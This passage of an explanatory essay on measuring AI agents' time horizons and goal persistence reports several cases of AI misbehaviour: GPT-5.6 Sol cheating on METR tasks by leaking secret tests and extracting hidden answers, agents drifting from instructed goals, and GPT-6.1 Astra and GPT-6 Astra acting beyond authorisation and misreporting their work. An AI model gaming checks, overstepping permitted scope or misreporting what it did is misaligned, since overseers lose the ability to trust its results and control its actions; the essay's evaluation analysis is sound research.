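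An evaluator can ask by what factor a task must be lengthened for the chance of succeeding in one attempt to equal the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at the shorter task. Zhao shows that this factor is 2^(1/k), where k is above 1 if the hazard rises and below 1 if it falls. A factor of 2 means the hazard is constant.

In METR's public data, Zhao found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models tested on the original suite, the typical factor was about 1.3, and the confidence intervals indicated a rising hazard even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. On the newer suite, this result held for most of the leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts.

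The method also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks contain the same mixture of difficulty as short ones. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and Zhao reports checking it personally. The negative result, that METR's curves don't show a falling hazard, is much better supported than the suggestion that the hazard rises.

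If it does rise, self-conditioning is a natural explanation, because an agent that has made more mistakes would be more likely to make another. But Zhao points out that a task's difficulty for an agent might instead grow faster than the time a person needs to complete it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole of a software project. Sinha and colleagues could do this with running totals because each turn was as hard as the last. It would be much harder with a real project, whose final stages may be difficult for reasons unrelated to what came before.

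### One model with three time horizons

The horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

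METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies each method to an invented case where the bug-repairing agent attempts ten long jobs. It completes four honestly, fails two honestly and gets through the other four by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Invented agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4/10 = 40% |
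| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 4/6 = 67% |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | | 8/10 = 80% |

The invented agent shows why the estimates are so far apart. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, jobs of this length are beyond the agent's 50% horizon, but under the other two rules they are within it. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its record are the same in every row.

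Each rule corresponds to a different goal the model might have. If the goal is to get a run marked as correct, the cheating worked, and the third row is the right measure of the model's ability to reach that goal. If the goal is to solve the task without cheating, the first row shows how often the model does so. But that figure combines ability with aim, because a model that cheats on a problem it could have solved gets the same score as one that could pass only by cheating.

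Discarding the cheated runs is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since a model that is looking for the answer key isn't trying to solve the problem. But here it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is enormous. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes the tasks it finds hardest and makes it look more able than it is.

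The choice of rule can even reverse a comparison between versions. Suppose the developers train the bug-repairing agent not to cheat, which changes its aim but not its skills, and it then solves two of the four jobs it used to cheat on. Its success rate is now 60% under every rule, which is a rise from 40% if cheating counts as failure and a fall from 80% if it counts as success.

A better test would be to fix the bugs and rerun the affected tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved them without cheating, it had the ability and wasn't using it. If it failed, the cheating had hidden a lack of ability. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should also check that the model understood the rules.

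METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The two higher ones are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, but it had to base this on evidence from outside its own test, namely scores OpenAI supplied from other tests and the long-term trend.

In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,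 its staff found none of them useful.

Judgement tasks have no hidden tests for a model to find, but it can still be unclear what the model is aiming for. A model might design a useless evaluation because it can't tell what would be useful, or because it is aiming for something that merely looks like an evaluation. METR could investigate this by asking models to rank evaluations whose usefulness its staff already know. A model that ranked them well but kept designing useless ones would at least know what a good evaluation looks like. A lack of judgement seems more likely, since in the update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

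## Keeping the same goal when conditions change

An agent can also fail at a long task because it has started pursuing a different goal, even if it still plans, writes code and checks its results as well as before. A success rate doesn't show why the agent failed, so researchers have looked for conditions in which an agent's skills should carry over but its goal might not.

### A coin that moved

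*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. In these levels, an agent whose goal was to get the coin would earn the same reward as one whose goal was just to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach, it still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

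In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. If it died or got stuck instead, that would be a failure of capability.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. Agents of this type have an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. Although the actor did not stop at the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

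When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent collected it far more reliably in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on it.

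They also defined the distinction formally, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions but its behaviour still fits some goal better than a list of responses. On a 20-by-20 grid, routes that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for routes that wandered at random until they met a memorised path. The definition sorted these cases correctly, but the researchers had built the routes by rule to be clear examples. They add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

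### Blind to the coin or not interested in it

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that an agent that runs past a coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Failing to recognise an object is normally a lack of ability, so their main example of a wrong goal could partly reflect poor vision.

Training with randomly placed coins doesn't settle the matter, because it gives the agent both a reason to go to coins and practice in seeing them. One small clue is that even the agent that had only found coins at the right-hand end missed fewer of them than it would have if they had been invisible. But *CoinRun* (2023) reports an advantage of 3.63% for a similarly trained agent and suggests that such an advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

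A better test would be to freeze the image-processing network that the actor and critic share, then retrain only the actor on levels with randomly placed coins. If the agent soon learned to collect the coins, it could already detect them before the retraining. If it never learned, the shared network had probably not been distinguishing them.

Failure to recognise the goal is a less likely explanation in another of the study's games, in which the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had been opening chests throughout, so it evidently recognised them. As with the useless key in the grid-navigation study, the agent seems to have come to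 pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to a reward. Ability still plays some part, because knowing when to stop requires comparing the number of keys with the number of chests. The agent also sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed those it already had.

A more basic problem is that CoinRun's training levels contained nothing to show that the coin mattered and the right-hand end didn't, so even an agent with perfect vision couldn't have learned from them which one its developers meant. The same problem arose in a maze experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and whether that was a mistake depends on whether the developers cared about colour or shape.

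Some agents may be better than others at noticing such ambiguities. *CoinRun* describes a method that continued training on levels where the coins had been moved, without any information about reward there, and produced an agent that collected the coins. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related point that an agent that sets its own targets needs ability to judge a proposed target, because it has to understand whether and how it could reach it.

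The distinction therefore holds up well for running and jumping, which the agent could still do while it ran to the wrong place, but less well for working out what the goal is. The agent's own goal was never the one its developers intended, but it kept that goal when conditions changed, even when that meant running through a wall, so CoinRun isn't an example of poor persistence.

### A fund manager under pressure

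In *goal drift*, by contrast, an agent starts with the goal it was given and moves away from it over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models run a simulated hedge fund with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the model receives a budget and a list of stocks, can look up the companies' emissions, and buys or sells. In the published examples, the polluting stocks grow by about 8% to 11% a quarter and the clean ones by less than 2%, so the model can't pursue both goals at once.

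The model then comes under pressure. If its goal is to cut emissions, it receives complaints from pension funds about their returns and news articles praising competitors that have dropped their environmental rules. Once it gives in, it receives more articles congratulating it. None of the messages includes an instruction to change its goal.

A second version tests whether the model can return to a goal after a detour. The model is instructed to maximise profits until the fund reaches $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell the polluting stocks. It has to check the total itself. The first phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, and only the ten quarters after it count towards the score.

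Arike and colleagues score two kinds of drift, each against a baseline run of the same model without pressure or a detour:

drift by action = φ_baseline − φ_test,

drift by inaction = ψ_test − ψ_baseline.

Here φ is the share of the available money the model puts into stocks that fit its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still held in stocks from the detour. If a model invests 80% of its money in clean stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift by action is 0.2. If polluting stocks make up 5% of its final portfolio in the baseline run and 40% after the detour, its drift by inaction is 0.35. Negative results count as zero.

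The baseline partly controls for ability, because a model that always misreads the emissions data will do so in both runs. But it doesn't control for abilities that decline as the text gets longer or the distractions increase. Replacing negative results with zero also makes chance variation look like drift, just as the cap on Rabanser and colleagues' robustness ratios can make it look like a loss of robustness.

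The study tested four models from 2024. The middle column of the table gives drift by action when the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated that goal.

| | Under pressure, profit goal | After a detour, emissions goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift by action in 240 runs, and slight drift by inaction in the hardest conditions |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | More drift than Haiku after 32 and 64 quarters without pressure |
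| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no drift by action without pressure, but growing drift by inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

The two more capable models drifted furthest in the middle column, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the steadiest in the right-hand one. So more capable models aren't always more persistent. When the goal was to cut emissions, the plain instructions produced less drift, between 0.25 and 0.37. Arike and colleagues can't say whether this is because the models gave emissions more weight or because the messages they received were less persuasive.

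Stronger instructions nearly eliminated drift under pressure. They told the model that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should use its whole budget. Part of that improvement may come from the scoring, because the baseline runs always used the stronger instructions. A model given the plain instructions could be scored as drifting only because nobody had told it to spend everything or to ignore the other goal. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), which adapts the two scores, goes further in its title and attributes agents' compliance to deployment practice rather than model capability.

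### Why the models drifted

The distance back to the original instruction explains little of the drift that models show after a long detour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift by inaction.

A long detour might also cause drift by leaving the model with a complicated portfolio. But when the researchers kept the portfolio and deleted the record of how the model had built it, drift no longer rose significantly with the length of the detour. This is good evidence that the models had the skill to sell the polluting stocks. Seeing their own record of buying those stocks quarter after quarter seems to have held them back, much as a record of wrong totals led to more wrong totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

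Arike and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call pattern-matching. They tested it further by replacing the model's side of the detour with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. The evidence is only suggestive, as they acknowledge, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. The test also reveals a weakness in the score, since a model that copied the strings and produced gibberish would buy nothing and get the maximum score for drift without having adopted another goal.

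They also swapped histories between the steadiest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least steady, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's history, in which the written reasoning repeatedly referred back to the goal. Sonnet drifted a little when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. Most of these differences weren't significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

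### Forgotten goals and changed ones

A high drift score can mean either that a model has lost track of its instructions or that it remembers them but is acting on something else. Arike and colleagues collected some evidence on which was happening by asking each model, at the end of a run, what goal it was following. The answers generally matched the scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a drifted goal.

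The individual answers are more useful than the match because they distinguish two failures that the scores would both record as drift. After a 64-quarter detour, Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't forgotten its instructions. It correctly described both phases, including the order to ignore growth, then said that it was now choosing stocks purely for growth. In another run, GPT-4o correctly said that it was minimising emissions, and in the same answer listed two polluting stocks that it still needed to sell. It had apparently kept its goal but overlooked something.

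A model's description of its goal may be little more than a summary of the text in its context, so a behavioural test would be better. A critic of the "hot mess" study proposed one that would suit this case, which is to repeat the instruction just before each decision. If the model still drifted, that would suggest that something was outweighing the instruction.

Some drift may also be reasonable. A human manager told only to maximise profits might well respond if investors kept writing about polluted groundwater. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation is still an open problem, and that the measures proposed so far are early and not standardised.

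### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the hedge fund experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When given strong instructions and the profit goal, all the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

The models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After a 32-quarter detour by GPT-4o mini, most models put each new budget into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones.

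Menon and colleagues count it as drift when a model knows its goal but fails to carry it out, but the model may lack an ability or have misunderstood its instructions. GPT-5-mini's results support the second possibility. It fell short when the instructions didn't say that existing holdings were part of the budget, and did the job perfectly when the instructions said so.

In another test, Menon and colleagues silently replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these models had missed the change or ignored it. The reasoning version of Claude was much better at switching to the new goal.

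In a hospital version, the model had to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, however ill they were. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the recent models resisted the pressure to put the sickest first, so they scored well for persistence, though few people would want a hospital agent to behave this way.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating changed aims from lapses. The agents received 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction told the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, and its counterpart forbade this for security. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the instruction.

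The agents broke instructions that went against security or privacy much more often than instructions that protected them. GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check for speed. When the comments argued for security, it never broke this instruction on its first task but always did on its ninth. The asymmetry between the two kinds of instruction doesn't by itself show that the agents' goals changed, because an agent that forgot its instruction would fall back on its habits, and training has probably made those habits secure.

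The comparison with runs that had no comments is more informative. In those runs, GPT-5 mini was told to pass on user records without anonymizing them, and it complied almost every time over 12 tasks. When comments argued for privacy, it almost always broke the same instruction. Forgetting should have affected both sets of runs, so the comments must have changed what the model was trying to do. It is less clear whether this change was wrong, since some comments claimed to be mandatory notices from auditors.

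Saebo and colleagues also counted violations in two ways. An automatic check recorded every violation, and a language model looked for those the agent had openly planned. Without any comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to write the passwords into the code, but the language model found no openly planned violations. The researchers suggest these were failures of capability. An agent could break a rule on purpose without saying so, but using both counts is still clearly better than using a single drift score.

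Agents seem to stick to ordinary goals well over hours of work. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), models from 2026 built browser games over roughly a thousand model calls each, with their context condensed several times. They stayed on the goal 96% to 100% of the time. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, but it never left the goal, and nearly all of the unplanned work served it. This shows why an evaluator should measure persistence against the goal rather than the agent's first plan. Building a game is probably an easier test of persistence than resisting a campaign of emails.

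### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The published accounts mostly relay a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September and give no test scores. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that in internal tests the model was more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete.

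GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct had got worse. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

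At least part of what looks like a gain in ability was a gain in extent and persistence, because a less lazy model applies more of the ability it already has or keeps going for longer. The same change could also have caused the bad conduct, since an agent determined to finish will be more inclined to go around an obstacle than to stop and ask. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI's problem in much this way, as a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised acts.

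Suppose the bug-repairing agent's success rate rises from 60% to 75% because it now uses a password it found and had no permission to use. The earlier version may have been just as able to use it. The later version is no better at programming and pursues repairs more fully, but it gives less weight to its user's limits. For GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement was of this kind. OpenAI could find out by giving both versions the same tasks twice, first with every tool permitted to compare what they can do, then with some tools forbidden to see how far each version respects the limits.

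Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, through simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rise could reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness, because the figure counts only completed attacks. But in some runs GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A failure to understand the limit can't explain what it did in those runs. The institute cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

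OpenAI intends to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If the retrained model stayed within its limits and did as well as before on tasks where every tool was permitted, that would be much better evidence that conduct can change separately from ability. If it stayed within its limits but went back to leaving tasks unfinished, the persistence and the overreach probably had the same source.
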